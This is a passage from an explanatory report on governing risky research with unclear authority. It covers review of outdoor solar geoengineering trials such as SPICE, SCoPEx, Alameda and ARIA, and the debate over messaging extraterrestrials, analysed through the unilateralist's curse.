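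Openness would not have protected the 2024 policy from cancellation either, because a president can withdraw an earlier president's policy. Congress could better protect a board by establishing it in law. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would do this for a Life Sciences Research Security Board. Senator Rand Paul reported the bill from committee that September. The 2024 text of the bill makes the board an independent agency and requires the president to appoint its members without regard to their politics. A later president could still choose like-minded members, but could not abolish the board without Congress.

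## Reviewing outdoor trials of solar geoengineering

In disputes over outdoor trials of solar geoengineering, both sides usually agree that the experiment itself is harmless. In 2011, British researchers planned to spray about two bathtubs' worth of water from a balloon. Nobody thought the water was dangerous, but opponents fought the plan because of what it might lead to. A board that reviews pathogen research, by contrast, mainly asks whether the proposed experiment could start an outbreak.

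### What the technology would do

The most studied method, stratospheric aerosol injection, mimics volcanic eruptions. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it would form tiny droplets that reflect some sunlight back to space. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the world by roughly half a degree Celsius for a year or so. Another method, marine cloud brightening, would spray fine sea-salt particles into low clouds over the ocean to make them whiter.

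According to Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026), injection could start to lower the average temperature within months. But the cooling would be uneven and would change rainfall. In some regions, climate models differ even on whether rainfall would increase or decrease.

Opponents fear that trials will lead to worldwide use, which a few powerful countries could begin without the consent of the rest. They also fear that governments will cut emissions less if they expect a technical fix. Jinnah and Dove (2025), in *Solar radiation management*, describe this worry as a main reason research was taboo for so long, although experts still dispute whether governments would respond this way. If a war or an economic collapse stopped the injections, the droplets would fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, and the world could quickly face all the warming they had offset.

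### Why a safety review could not settle the dispute

The expected harm of a trial has two parts:

expected harm = direct harm + (change in the chance of worldwide use × net harm of worldwide use)

A physical safety review can estimate a trial's direct harm, which is close to zero for the trials proposed so far. The indirect effects depend on politics, and supporters and opponents of trials disagree even about whether those effects would be harmful or beneficial. A trial might make worldwide use more likely by improving the equipment and creating careers and companies that depend on it. It might also make use less likely by showing that the method works badly. Some supporters add that in a hot enough world the technology could do more good than harm.

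Hansson would set aside a fear if the opposite effect were equally plausible and important. Here both sides can give reasons, so neither can use this test to dismiss the other. Stilgoe (2015), in *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*, quotes the climate scientist Raymond Pierrehumbert, who called field experiments "a dangerous step on the way to deployment". Even David Keith, a leading geoengineering researcher who wanted to run such experiments, had said that experiments with trivial environmental effects could have "non-trivial implications".

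Some researchers hoped to avoid this argument by setting size limits. Keith and the lawyer Edward Parson proposed banning experiments above an upper limit and freely allowing those below a lower one. An international group co-founded by the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, could not agree on whether to set such limits or where. A lower limit would avoid pointless environmental reviews of harmless experiments, but Stilgoe observed that the balloon test had caused controversy even though everyone accepted that it was environmentally harmless.

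The boundary between testing the technology and using it is no clearer for large experiments. Because the climate varies so much naturally, some scientists think only full-scale use could show the technology's effects, but others think smaller, carefully varied releases would be enough.

### SPICE: a panel that asked about the future

Researchers on SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a project run by several British universities, wanted to pump 150 litres of water through a hose to a tethered balloon one kilometre up. The apparatus would have been a one-twentieth scale model of a system for reaching the stratosphere.

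The UK research councils, which paid for the project, held back the money for the balloon until a "stage-gate" panel had advised them. The panel consisted of an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, two social scientists and an adviser to an environmental group. It applied five criteria:

1. The test was safe, and the team had identified and managed the main risks.
2. The test complied with the relevant regulations.
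3. The team would explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly.
4. The team had described possible future uses and their effects, and would review them as new information came in.
5. The team had ways to find out what the public and interested groups thought of those uses.

The panel was satisfied on the first two criteria and asked for more work on the others. The last two cover questions that a safety review leaves out, so this panel improved on the ones that assessed the colliders. But none of the criteria covered what should happen if most people disliked the idea.

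About a year into the SPICE project, many of its members learned of a conflict of interest. Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* reported that Peter Davidson, a consultant, and two Cambridge engineers, Hugh Hunt and Chris Burgoyne, had applied for a patent on the delivery system before anyone proposed SPICE. The team had agreed not to profit from the project's results. Matt Watson, the lead scientist, said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012) that the news had caused him and others "significant discomfort". Hunt, also on the team, answered that patents are normal in engineering and that any income would go to charity.

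The team cancelled the balloon test in May 2012, and its members gave different reasons. Watson cited the patent and the lack of international rules, and said that proper consultation would take so long that the results would lose their value to the project. Hunt said the team was tired of waiting for the funder's permission. The funder had neither approved the test nor definitively refused it, so nobody found out how much consultation would have been enough.

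Keith objected instead that the test would help make delivery cheaper, and he thought cost was "the one problem" the technology did not have. The open questions were who would control it and what it would do to the environment. The panel's five criteria did not include whether the balloon test would answer an important question, although the research councils had considered the project's science when they chose to fund it.

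### SCoPEx: a committee that arrived late

Keith was by then planning his own experiment at Harvard, which the chemist Frank Keutsch later led. In SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, a balloon with propellers would release a small plume of particles about 20 kilometres up and fly back through it to measure how the particles behaved. The researchers estimated that the plume would affect the climate less than a single airline flight.

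Harvard appointed an outside advisory committee for the SCoPEx experiment in 2019, according to Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*. The university whose professors wanted to run the experiment therefore chose its reviewers. The committee set up reviews of the project's funding, scientific merit, legality and engagement with society. Louise Bedsworth, who chaired it for part of its existence, wrote in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* that the committee began several years after the project did. To outsiders it looked like an afterthought, and some accused Harvard of creating it to justify the experiment.

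The committee was first asked to review a flight that would release nothing. The team planned to try out the balloon's winch, propellers and radio links over Kiruna, in northern Sweden, in June 2021. According to the Keutsch Group, operators around the world had launched more than 300 stratospheric balloons in 2019, so this was a fairly standard flight. The researchers asked the committee to decide by mid-February whether the flight could go ahead.

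Late that month the Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations in four countries, asked for the flight to be cancelled. In the *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, the council and several Swedish environmental groups argued that the technology carried "risks of catastrophic consequences" and that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society at large. The committee recommended suspending test flights in Sweden until the Swedish public had been able to take part in a proper discussion. At the end of March, the Swedish Space Corporation and Harvard called off the June flight.

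The committee seems to have been more than a formality, because it held up a flight that posed no unusual physical risk. But the team had already chosen a site and a launch company. The council also objected to the technology itself, so no change to the flight could have met its objection. In June the council wrote to Harvard asking it to end the whole project, and more than 35 Indigenous organisations signed the letter, according to Geoengineering Monitor's campaign page *Support Indigenous Peoples calling for Harvard to shut down the SCoPEx*. The signatories also attributed the cancellation of an earlier flight in the United States to Indigenous protests, whereas the researchers said that their American contractor could not get launch services.

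The public discussion in Sweden never took place. The researchers suspended the project in 2023, and Harvard announced its end in March 2024. According to Bedsworth, one of SCoPEx's lead researchers later said that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". Bedsworth feared that others would draw the same lesson. Talati, who co-chaired the committee at the end, rejects the view that SCoPEx proved review unworkable for small experiments. In *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?*, members of the committee called for standard rules set before a project begins, so that each new committee need not invent its own.

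### Alameda: a trial that began before the city knew much about it

Being less open about its plans did not help the next group. In April 2024, researchers led by the University of Washington began spraying sea-salt particles across the deck of the USS *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, California. They were studying how the particles spread and did not try to brighten any clouds. The city had received little warning and soon told them to stop.

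Consultants for the city found no significant danger to health, but in June the council voted unanimously against letting the work resume. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) quotes a speaker at the meeting who accused the researchers of going "to great lengths to avoid any public scrutiny" until the project was running. Bedsworth thought the experiment was well designed but respected the council's decision. She attributed it partly to the lack of a genuine public process.

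In 2025 E&E News reported, from documents it obtained, that the team had already discussed a later test over about 10,000 square kilometres of ocean. A small trial can be a sensible first step towards a larger one, but people have reason to feel misled if they hear about the larger one only afterwards.

### ARIA: conditions first, then the experiment

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to avoid these mistakes in a £56.8 million programme with 22 research teams, five of which plan outdoor experiments. ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance* requires each experiment to be limited in size and to release nothing toxic, and its effects must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. Independent experts assess its environmental and legal effects, and ARIA publishes their findings. The team has to consult people near the site, who can help design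 the experiment, and ARIA puts it on hold if local support is too weak. Every team has also signed a pledge to publish its data and let other researchers use its patents free of charge, which would have removed part of the problem at SPICE.

An oversight committee of outside experts then recommends approval, changes or refusal. Its eight members include Talati and Stilgoe. As at Harvard, the organisation that wants the research done appointed the committee. ARIA's chief executive, who answers to Parliament, makes the final decision, but he has to publish the committee's letter and his reply before an experiment starts and explain any departure from its advice. The members may criticise him in public.

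The committee has ruled on one project so far, an attempt to thicken Arctic sea ice, which reflects much more sunlight than open water. Two teams in Nunavut, northern Canada, would pump seawater onto the ice in winter to freeze. In December 2025 ARIA's Oversight Committee (2025) recommended approval with conditions. The local communities had been consulted at length, but the committee also wanted ARIA to do its best to get consent from two wider bodies, the Inuit Circumpolar Council and Canada's national Inuit organisation. It suggested that ARIA could consider postponing the work if they did not consent.

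The committee's reason was what the work might lead to. ARIA says it does not fund deployment, but one of the project's partners, a Cambridge research centre, describes its mission as finding methods that can be "rolled out at scale within the next 5-10 years". The committee wrote that this larger context "cannot be ignored".

Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, replied nine days later. His letter, *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (ARIA, 2025), approved the funding on condition that an independent assessment confirmed the work was lawful. He judged the two communities' consent sufficient, and told his staff to consult the wider bodies before the experiments started and build their consent over time. He did not mention postponement, and work began in January 2026. Outsiders can at least read both letters and see where he and the committee differed, which they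 could not do with the American pathogen reviews after 2017.

ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* gives the position of all five experiments as of August 2026.

| Experiment | Place | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Thickening sea ice | Nunavut, Canada | Under way since January 2026, starting with 0.1 square kilometres |
| Spraying seawater to brighten clouds | Great Barrier Reef, Australia | Continues an earlier Australian project; more outdoor work planned |
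| Spraying seawater to brighten clouds | UK, no site chosen | Not before 2028, and only with further funding |
| Giving fog an electric charge | UK, no site chosen | Equipment tests in winter 2026; experiment in winter 2027 if approved |
| Exposing mineral dust to the stratosphere in a sealed container | UK or abroad | Early planning |

An early field test of ice thickening in Nunavut gave promising results, but Pare (2026, *First experiment to thicken Arctic ice with seawater shows promise*) reported serious doubt that the method could work on a large scale. No ARIA experiment will release reflective particles into the stratosphere, so ARIA's process has not yet been tested on the method that worries opponents most.

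### The case for a ban and the case for research

In 2022 a group of academics proposed an international Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement. Governments would commit not to fund the technology, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents on it, use it or support it in international bodies. The strongest argument for the agreement is that no existing institution could fairly decide how much to cool the planet over decades, or enforce that decision, and better research on droplets would not change this.

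Three crisis simulations funded by ARIA suggest that a claim to be doing research could easily serve as cover. In the simulations, 35 academics, officials and campaigners played governments and other parties negotiating over stratospheric injection. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) reports that none of the three groups agreed on a system of rules. Players exploited the unclear line between research and use to protect their own countries' experiments, and often ignored the scientists in the room. However, three role-playing exercises cannot predict real diplomacy.

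The best argument for research is that the technology would be available even if nobody studied it. Aircraft and sulphur already exist, and a government facing a disastrous heatwave might try injection even without good evidence. Symes (2026), who directs ARIA's programme, points out in *Exploring Climate Cooling* that current policies would lead to at least 2.8 degrees of warming, and argues that anyone weighing the risks of research should compare them with the risks of that warming.

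Outdoor work could also answer questions that models cannot. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) sets out a research plan from the organisation Reflective. Today's models differ by about a factor of two on how much a given amount of sulphur would cool the planet, and about 40% of the disagreement comes from how the particles form and grow. The first outdoor phase would release about 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, less than a millionth of what Pinatubo released, and might reduce the uncertainty about cooling by a quarter. Reaching a decision on whether to begin gradual cooling would take at least ten years and $370 million.

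Before each later phase, independent parties would judge the results against criteria fixed in advance, and work that didn't meet them would stop or be repeated. This answers the fear that research cannot stop well, but Gruener describes no such checkpoint before the first outdoor releases. Those releases would probably also break ARIA's 24-hour rule, because the droplets stay in the stratosphere for much longer.

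SPICE, SCoPEx and the Alameda project all ended early and none led to wider use, so the record so far does not support the idea that one trial leads inevitably to the next. But they ended because of public opposition, delay or conflicts of interest, rather than because researchers had found that the technology worked badly. Nobody has yet shown that a geoengineering programme would stop if the evidence went against it. On balance, the case for small trials is stronger than the case for banning them, provided that someone outside the programme can end it.

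### Treaties, state bans and private companies

International decisions have left most of the review of outdoor trials to national governments. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments not to allow geoengineering that might affect biodiversity until there was an adequate scientific basis for it. They exempted small studies "in a controlled setting" but did not say whether that could include the open air. The decision is not binding, and the United States has never joined the convention. The same year, scientists held a meeting at Asilomar, modeled on the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA, to draft principles for climate research, but these were also voluntary.

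A 2013 amendment to the London Protocol, a treaty against dumping waste at sea, could have more force. It would regulate marine geoengineering and allow research only after an assessment, but too few countries have ratified it for it to take effect. So far it covers only fertilising the ocean to grow algae, though members have considered adding cloud brightening. At the UN Environment Assembly, two attempts to pass a resolution on solar geoengineering failed.

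Some American states have banned the technology outright, including Tennessee in 2024 and Florida and Louisiana in 2025. Offenders in Florida face up to five years in prison. These laws do not usefully distinguish a small experiment from an attempt to cool the planet. Some of their supporters also believe the conspiracy theory that aircraft trails contain secretly sprayed chemicals. Although a state can stop a local balloon launch, it cannot prevent the effects of particles released elsewhere.

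Private companies can avoid the reviews that researchers face. In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking the government. The company later sold "cooling credits" to pay for more launches. Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments. The amounts of sulphur dioxide were trivial, but the launches showed that one enthusiast can act while everyone else holds back, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. American federal law requires people who try to modify the weather to report it, but not to get permission.

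Stardust, an Israeli-American company, is a more serious test of how outdoor trials are reviewed. It is developing its own reflective particle, which it hopes governments will pay to use, and by late 2025 it had raised about $75 million, roughly as much as ARIA's whole programme. It commissioned advice on governance from Janos Pasztor, a former UN climate official, but no outside body could make it follow that advice. A company with investors to repay also has a stronger reason than a university to want a favourable verdict on the technology.

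### What consultation achieved

The Arctic project got the furthest partly because its researchers consulted local people early. They had presented their plans to the hunters' and trappers' organisation in Cambridge Bay by 2023, and it sent a letter of support in November 2025. The people there know the ice, would bear any direct harm from the experiment and could refuse it. Earlier talks in Sweden might not have changed the Saami Council's position, but the researchers would have learned of its objection before scheduling a test flight.

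Local consent cannot settle whether the world should use the technology. Two communities in Nunavut can accept pumps on their own ice, but they cannot speak for people elsewhere whose weather might change if others used the method on a large scale. Even the wider Inuit bodies could speak only for Inuit. DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions* reports that participants at an Arctic conference in October 2026 wanted a say before research plans were under way. It also notes that few people from poorer countries were at a geoengineering summit held days later.

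Consultation also reaches only researchers who agree to it. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* notes that visible experiments have met strong opposition while similar work has advanced in less visible settings. Talati told Mongabay in *Geoengineering gains momentum but governance is lacking critics say* (2024) that the "biggest problem" was the lack of a coordinated system for approving small field experiments. Requiring a national permit for every outdoor release, whoever pays for it, would at least hold Stardust to the same rules as a university.

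## Deciding whether to message extraterrestrials when no one has authority

Nobody has clear authority over radio messages to other stars, whereas a government can require a permit before anyone releases particles over its territory. Astronomers have listened for signals from other civilisations since 1960, which is known as the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). Some people also want to transmit, which they call messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) or Active SETI. Anyone with access to a powerful enough dish can transmit, and researchers have argued for half a century about whether senders should first consult the rest of the world.

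### From Arecibo to the 2015 statement

On November 16, 1974, guests gathered at the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to celebrate an upgrade. According to Astronomy's *Nov. 16, 1974* (2025), the staff marked the occasion by transmitting 1,679 bits of data, which the audience heard as nearly three minutes of two tones. Arranged in 73 rows of 23, the bits formed a picture that included a human figure and the double helix of DNA. Frank Drake, who had run the first radio search for extraterrestrials in 1960, led the team that composed the message. It was aimed at a star cluster that Supercluster puts 22,500 light years away, so any reply would take 45,000 years to arrive.

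Martin Ryle, Britain's Astronomer Royal, protested that any creatures out there might be "malevolent or hungry". According to daviddarling.info, he asked the International Astronomical Union to condemn messages to extraterrestrials, and Drake answered that it was too late to worry. Michael Michaud, an American diplomat, proposed a public discussion of the possible benefits and risks of contact.

The next important sender was Alexander Zaitsev, a Russian radio scientist who used a 70-metre dish at Yevpatoria in Crimea. *Quantifying Past Transmissions Using the San Marino Scale* (Shuch and Almar, 2007) lists two "Cosmic Calls" and a "Teen-Age Message to the Stars" from there. A less serious sender was the maker of Doritos, which beamed a 30-second advertisement towards Ursa Major in 2008, according to Futurism's *To Serve Man*.

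In February 2015 a group that included the science-fiction writer David Brin and Elon Musk called for a "worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion" before anyone sent another message. The Space Review's *Who speaks for Earth, and does it really matter?* describes a debate that followed at a scientific meeting in California between Brin and two SETI Institute scientists who supported messaging, Seth Shostak and Douglas Vakoch. The worldwide discussion did not happen. Vakoch went on to lead a new organisation, METI International, which sent a coded message three times in October 2017 from a radar near Tromsø in Norway. Universe Today reports that the target was a faint star in the constellation Canis Minor.

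### The case against sending

Opponents of messaging argue that humans have had radio for little more than a century, so almost any other civilisation with radio would be older, and perhaps more powerful than people can imagine. Billingham and Benford (2011), in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate*, cite Stephen Hawking's comparison of humanity to the Caribbean peoples whom Columbus met. Nobody knows the listeners' motives. If they turned out to be dangerous, the harm could be total and would fall on people who had never heard of the message, and nobody could call the signal back.

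Michaud concluded that senders owe the public more than scientists usually do. In *Active SETI Is Not Scientific Research*, he described a transmission as a deliberate attempt to provoke a response, and complained that people who defended it as free speech seldom mentioned their responsibility to the human species. John Gertz, another critic, called METI "unwise, unscientific, potentially catastrophic, and unethical" (quoted in *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI*, 2017). He wanted a legal ban on messages stronger than a television broadcast.

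Brin's position is milder. He does not object to composing messages, and he resents the suggestion that he expects an invasion. In *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, he asks for conversation, patience and a proper risk analysis before any are sent. Such caution has precedent. Billingham and Benford point out that NASA quarantined the Apollo 11 astronauts after they returned from the Moon, because nobody could say that the risk of bringing back a dangerous organism was zero.

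A message could also do harm without any hostile aliens. *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (2022) argues that whoever made contact would have decided what humanity said first, and would have a monopoly on the conversation, at least initially. Other governments might badly want to break that monopoly.

The case for waiting does not depend on the probability of harm, because a message can still be sent after a ten-year delay but cannot be recalled once sent. In the meantime astronomers can listen, which carries much less risk. Billingham and Benford quote an estimate that past searches had covered the equivalent of 1.6 cups of water from the world's oceans. For a target as distant as Arecibo's, where a reply would take 45,000 years, a decade of consultation adds almost nothing to the wait.

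What the opponents lack is a worked-out mechanism. Critics of the colliders could describe step by step how a black hole might grow. Nobody can do the same for a civilisation that may not exist, and travel between stars would be slow and expensive on any known physics. Contact might equally bring knowledge that saves lives. In *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018), the value of sending is the product of two terms:

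value of messaging = chance that someone detects the message × average value of their response

The second term could be positive or negative, and the paper concludes that the question is "fundamentally undecidable". Hansson's test would set aside the fear of catastrophe if the opposite outcome were as plausible and as important, but it is hard to name a benefit that would matter as much as human extinction, and most of the benefits would still be available later.

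### The case for sending

Supporters of messaging make three main arguments. The first is that aliens could already detect Earth from its radar transmissions. In *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, Zaitsev accused people with "METI-phobia" of a double standard, because American and Russian missile-warning radars had been transmitting day and night since the 1960s. In *Rationale for METI* (2011), Zaitsev estimated that aliens were about a million times more likely to detect the radar that astronomers use to study asteroids and planets than to detect a deliberate message. Few people would want to switch off asteroid radar, because it can quickly reveal whether an object is on course to hit the Earth.

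The second argument is that a civilisation able to hurt us could find us anyway. Shostak conceded that present human receivers would need to be 100 to a million times more sensitive to pick up ordinary radio leakage from 100 light years away. But receivers improve about a hundredfold per century, and at that rate they would close the gap in one to three centuries. A civilisation capable of crossing interstellar space is presumably further ahead of us than that.

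The third is that silence has drawbacks. If every civilisation listens and none transmits, nobody will ever hear anything. According to *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020), Vakoch regards a message as an experiment to test whether a deliberate signal will bring a reply. Supporters think it sensible to try another method after decades of hearing nothing. Shostak also feared that a policy of hiding would "hamstring every future generation" by restricting powerful radio transmitters on Earth and elsewhere in the solar system. That is a strong objection to suppressing leakage, but a ban on deliberate messages would not affect radar or broadcasting.

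### How far the signals carry

The leakage argument includes a claim that people can check. In *Earth Detecting Earth*, Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025) calculated how far away a civilisation with our technology could detect us. For radio, they assumed an hour's observation with the Square Kilometre Array, a very large telescope under construction in South Africa and Australia. Billingham and Benford had earlier made a similar calculation for the first Cosmic Call, a 1999 message to stars between 32 and 70 light years away.

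| Signal from Earth | Range in light years |
|---|---|
| Planetary radar (Arecibo) | 12,000 |
| Cosmic Call, presence of a signal only | 648 |
| NASA's Deep Space Network, which talks to spacecraft | 65 |
| Cosmic Call, readable content | 19 |
| Nitrogen dioxide pollution | 5.7 |
| Mobile phone networks | 4 |

The table is only a rough comparison, because the two studies made different assumptions about the receiver, but it still undermines the popular version of the leakage argument. Phone networks are the strongest everyday leakage that Sheikh and colleagues measured, and their signal would become undetectable just short of the nearest star. Zaitsev's version holds up much better, because radar can be detected from further away than any message sent so far.

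The figure for the Deep Space Network is probably too low. Sheikh and colleagues gave its 70-metre dishes an effective power of about a billion watts, which is the power a transmitter radiating equally in every direction would need to look as bright. Billingham and Benford's formula gives about 500 billion watts for such a dish at the same frequency and transmitter power, which would extend the range to well over 1,000 light years.

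However, radar and spacecraft signals travel in narrow beams. Space Daily's *Humanity never chose to announce Earth to the galaxy* (2026) reports on a study of NASA's transmissions between 2005 and 2024, which found that an observer who saw Earth and Mars line up would have been inside a beam meant for Mars 77% of the time. An observer far from the plane of the planets would rarely have been in one. None of these signals has travelled anywhere near 12,000 light years, since the transmitters are only decades old. A message to a star that the beams have missed could therefore be the first strong signal to reach it.

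The same numbers also weaken the opponents' case. Billingham and Benford themselves calculated that even a listener with a Square Kilometre Array could not have read the Cosmic Call at any of its target stars. Their case for a moratorium is much stronger against future transmitters than against anything Zaitsev sent. They estimated that a beacon with a range of 1,000 light years would cost at least $1.2 billion.

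The leakage of our radar signals into space also doesn't show that a deliberate message is harmless, however far those signals travel. Supporters send messages in the hope that someone who has ignored our radar will answer. Any message worth sending for this purpose can therefore also attract attention that the radar did not.

### Rating a transmission

Some researchers hoped to avoid an all-or-nothing argument by rating each transmission. The Hungarian astronomer Iván Almár proposed the San Marino Scale in 2005, and the SETI committee of the International Academy of Astronautics, a body of space scientists and engineers, adopted it in 2007. IAA SETI Permanent Committee's *The San Marino Scale* gives the formula:

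San Marino Index = I + C

*I* measures the signal's strength on a logarithmic scale, compared with the Sun's radio output at the same frequency. *C* is a score for the kind of transmission. The SETI League, an association of amateur and professional searchers, lists five kinds in its online calculator, from the lowest score to the highest:

1. a beacon with no message, such as planetary radar
2. a sustained message aimed at no star in particular
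3. a special signal to chosen stars at a chosen time
4. a continuous broadband message
5. a reply to extraterrestrials who do not yet know about us

The total runs from 1 (insignificant) to 10. Centauri Dreams, a blog on interstellar research, reports a score of 4, or "moderate", for Invitation to ETI, a website addressed to any alien probe that might be reading the internet. The website has almost no signal strength but plenty of content.

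The scale's supporters proposed two thresholds. Transmissions scoring below the lower one would require no consultation, those above the upper one might warrant regulation, and those in between would be judged case by case. The supporters left the field to choose the numbers, a problem similar to the one that defeated Keith and Parson's proposal to limit geoengineering trials, which failed over where to set the limits.

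The formula adds *I* and *C*, which makes sense only if they are independent, but Shuch and Riggs (2008), in *Correcting for Interdependence of Terms in the San Marino Scale*, found a strong negative correlation between them. The strongest signals tend to be radar, which has no content. More fundamentally, the scale rates exposure rather than danger. Its designers drew on the Torino Scale for asteroids, which combines the chance of an impact with the damage it would do, but nobody can estimate the damage from contact.

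### A rule for replies and none for first messages

The academy's SETI committee had been trying to write rules since the 1980s. Under its voluntary declaration of 1989, scientists who detected a signal should check it, announce it openly, and send no response "until appropriate international consultations have taken place". John Billingham, the former head of NASA's SETI programme, led the drafting of a companion text on transmissions from Earth, which took much of the 1990s. In 2000 the academy presented both texts to the United Nations committee on outer space. Billingham and Benford say the committee raised no objection to the 1989 declaration, but it made neither text binding.

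By then Congress had cancelled NASA's programme and private groups had taken over much of the searching. According to the SETI League, the old protocols "began to appear irrelevant" to some of these groups. In 2003 a new chairman of the committee set out to revise the first text and complete the second. Michaud (2013), in *Remembering John Billingham*, writes that the members' differences over messages intended to attract attention "proved unbridgeable". Michaud and Billingham resigned in 2007.

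In *Shouting At the Cosmos*, Brin says that Michaud withdrew to protest against closed and apparently stage-managed meetings. Brin also withdrew, so this is one side's account. The split did not come from a lack of contact between the two camps, since Michaud had chaired the IAA SETI Permanent Committee's *Subcommittee on Issues of Policy Concerning Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, whose listed members include Billingham, Brin, Shostak and Vakoch.

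The committee shortened its declaration in 2010 and began another revision in 2022. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) describes the drafters' argument over the clause on replies. The drafters strengthened the clause in 2024, offered a weaker alternative in August 2025, and returned to a firm rule that September. They had invited more than 350 people to comment on the August draft and received 30 responses. *A new version of the SETI protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committee then approved the final text by a very large majority.

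The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (June 1, 2026) tells researchers to take part in international consultations on whether to answer a confirmed signal. Until those consultations finish, "no reply should be sent". They should go through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies, under procedures not yet written. A footnote excludes messages sent before any detection as a "separate and distinct subject".

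This leaves no rule for the least informed decision, whether to transmit before any signal has been detected. Billingham and Benford had argued that if people should consult before answering a known signal, they should certainly do so before transmitting without one. Vakoch disagrees. He told Boyle (2026), in *SETI Panel Revises Recommendations for Dealing With 'Disclosure Day'*, that international bodies "so far have refused to make this a priority" and would pay attention only after a detection, so until then METI researchers should carry on and recruit their own experts. He is probably right about the United Nations, but its lack of interest does not give a small group the right to decide for everyone.

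The rule on replies may also be hard to keep. Under the declaration, discoverers should publish their underlying data, preferably with open access. This is good scientific practice, and secrecy would create worse problems, but anyone with a large dish would then probably know where to point it. The rule applies to SETI researchers, who cannot stop anyone else from replying.

### The unilateralist's curse

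When many people can act alone, the outcome depends on the most enthusiastic of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this leads to too many harmful actions even if everyone is well-meaning and nobody is biased. Suppose that sending a message would in fact do more harm than good, and that each of *N* groups has an independent chance *p* of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that at least one group sends it is:

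P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. The table also shows how often a majority of the groups would make the same mistake.

| Number of groups | At least one wrongly acts | A majority wrongly approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.015% |
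| 20 | 88% | Less than 0.0001% |

To bring the risk with ten groups back to 10%, each would have to cut its error rate to about 1%. The number of groups is also growing. Shuch (2015), in *Who Speaks for Earth?*, observed that the equipment is now within reach of many institutions, businesses and individuals. The same arithmetic applies to private geoengineering releases and to competing AI developers, who may also have selfish reasons to act.

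The formula assumes that messaging is harmful, so it cannot be evidence that it is. If a message would do good, the most enthusiastic group gets it right and everyone benefits. The formula also assumes that groups make mistakes independently. Groups that rely on the same mistaken argument will tend to err together, which makes a lone mistake less likely than in the table and a mistaken majority much more likely.

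### Three remedies and their weaknesses

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which anyone who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to offset the unilateralist's curse. They suggest three ways to do this.

The simplest approach is for the groups to pool their evidence and talk until they agree. This works when they disagree because they have different evidence. In the METI dispute there is hardly any evidence to pool, as Brin acknowledged when he called it an important scientific field "without any subject matter". The academy's committee still split after years of discussion.

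A group can also correct its own judgement without talking to anyone. It asks what it should believe if it were the only one in favour, because only then does its decision make a difference. In one of the paper's models, a group acting alone should go ahead whenever it estimates the value of the act as above zero. If two groups could act, each should go ahead only if its estimate is at least 0.54, and with four groups, at least 1, where 1 is the typical size of an error. The groups that most need this correction are probably the least likely to make it, and it requires them to know roughly how many others could act and how large their own errors tend to be.

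The last option is to keep one's opinion but defer to a group decision. Existing law can serve this purpose, but national laws only move the problem from individuals to countries, because the most permissive country then decides for the rest. A majority vote does very well in the table, but it is hard to decide who should vote. If only people with transmitters can vote, most voters will be people who built or borrowed them because they like the idea of messaging. Everyone on Earth bears the risk, but no institution could hold a global vote. Where a real vote is impossible, a sender could imagine one and follow the likely result, though enthusiasts tend to overestimate how many people agree with them.

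The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research is the paper's example of deference that worked, and Centauri Dreams' *Freelancing an Interstellar Message* (2016) also recommends it as a model for METI. But a single meeting of biologists could end that pause, whereas Billingham and Benford wanted a moratorium until there was an international consensus, which is far harder to reach. Requiring everyone's agreement also reverses the curse, because it gives each participant a veto. If a message were a good idea, and each of ten groups had a 10% chance of wrongly opposing it, the chance that at least one would block it would again be 65%.

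Another objection is that mavericks have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues admit that, historically, their principle might have done more harm than good. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among officials with access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this record as a reason to reject the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies were so hostile to independent thinking that a push toward it helped. The record is even weaker evidence about METI, because none of those mavericks could have ended human history.

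### Who could actually refuse

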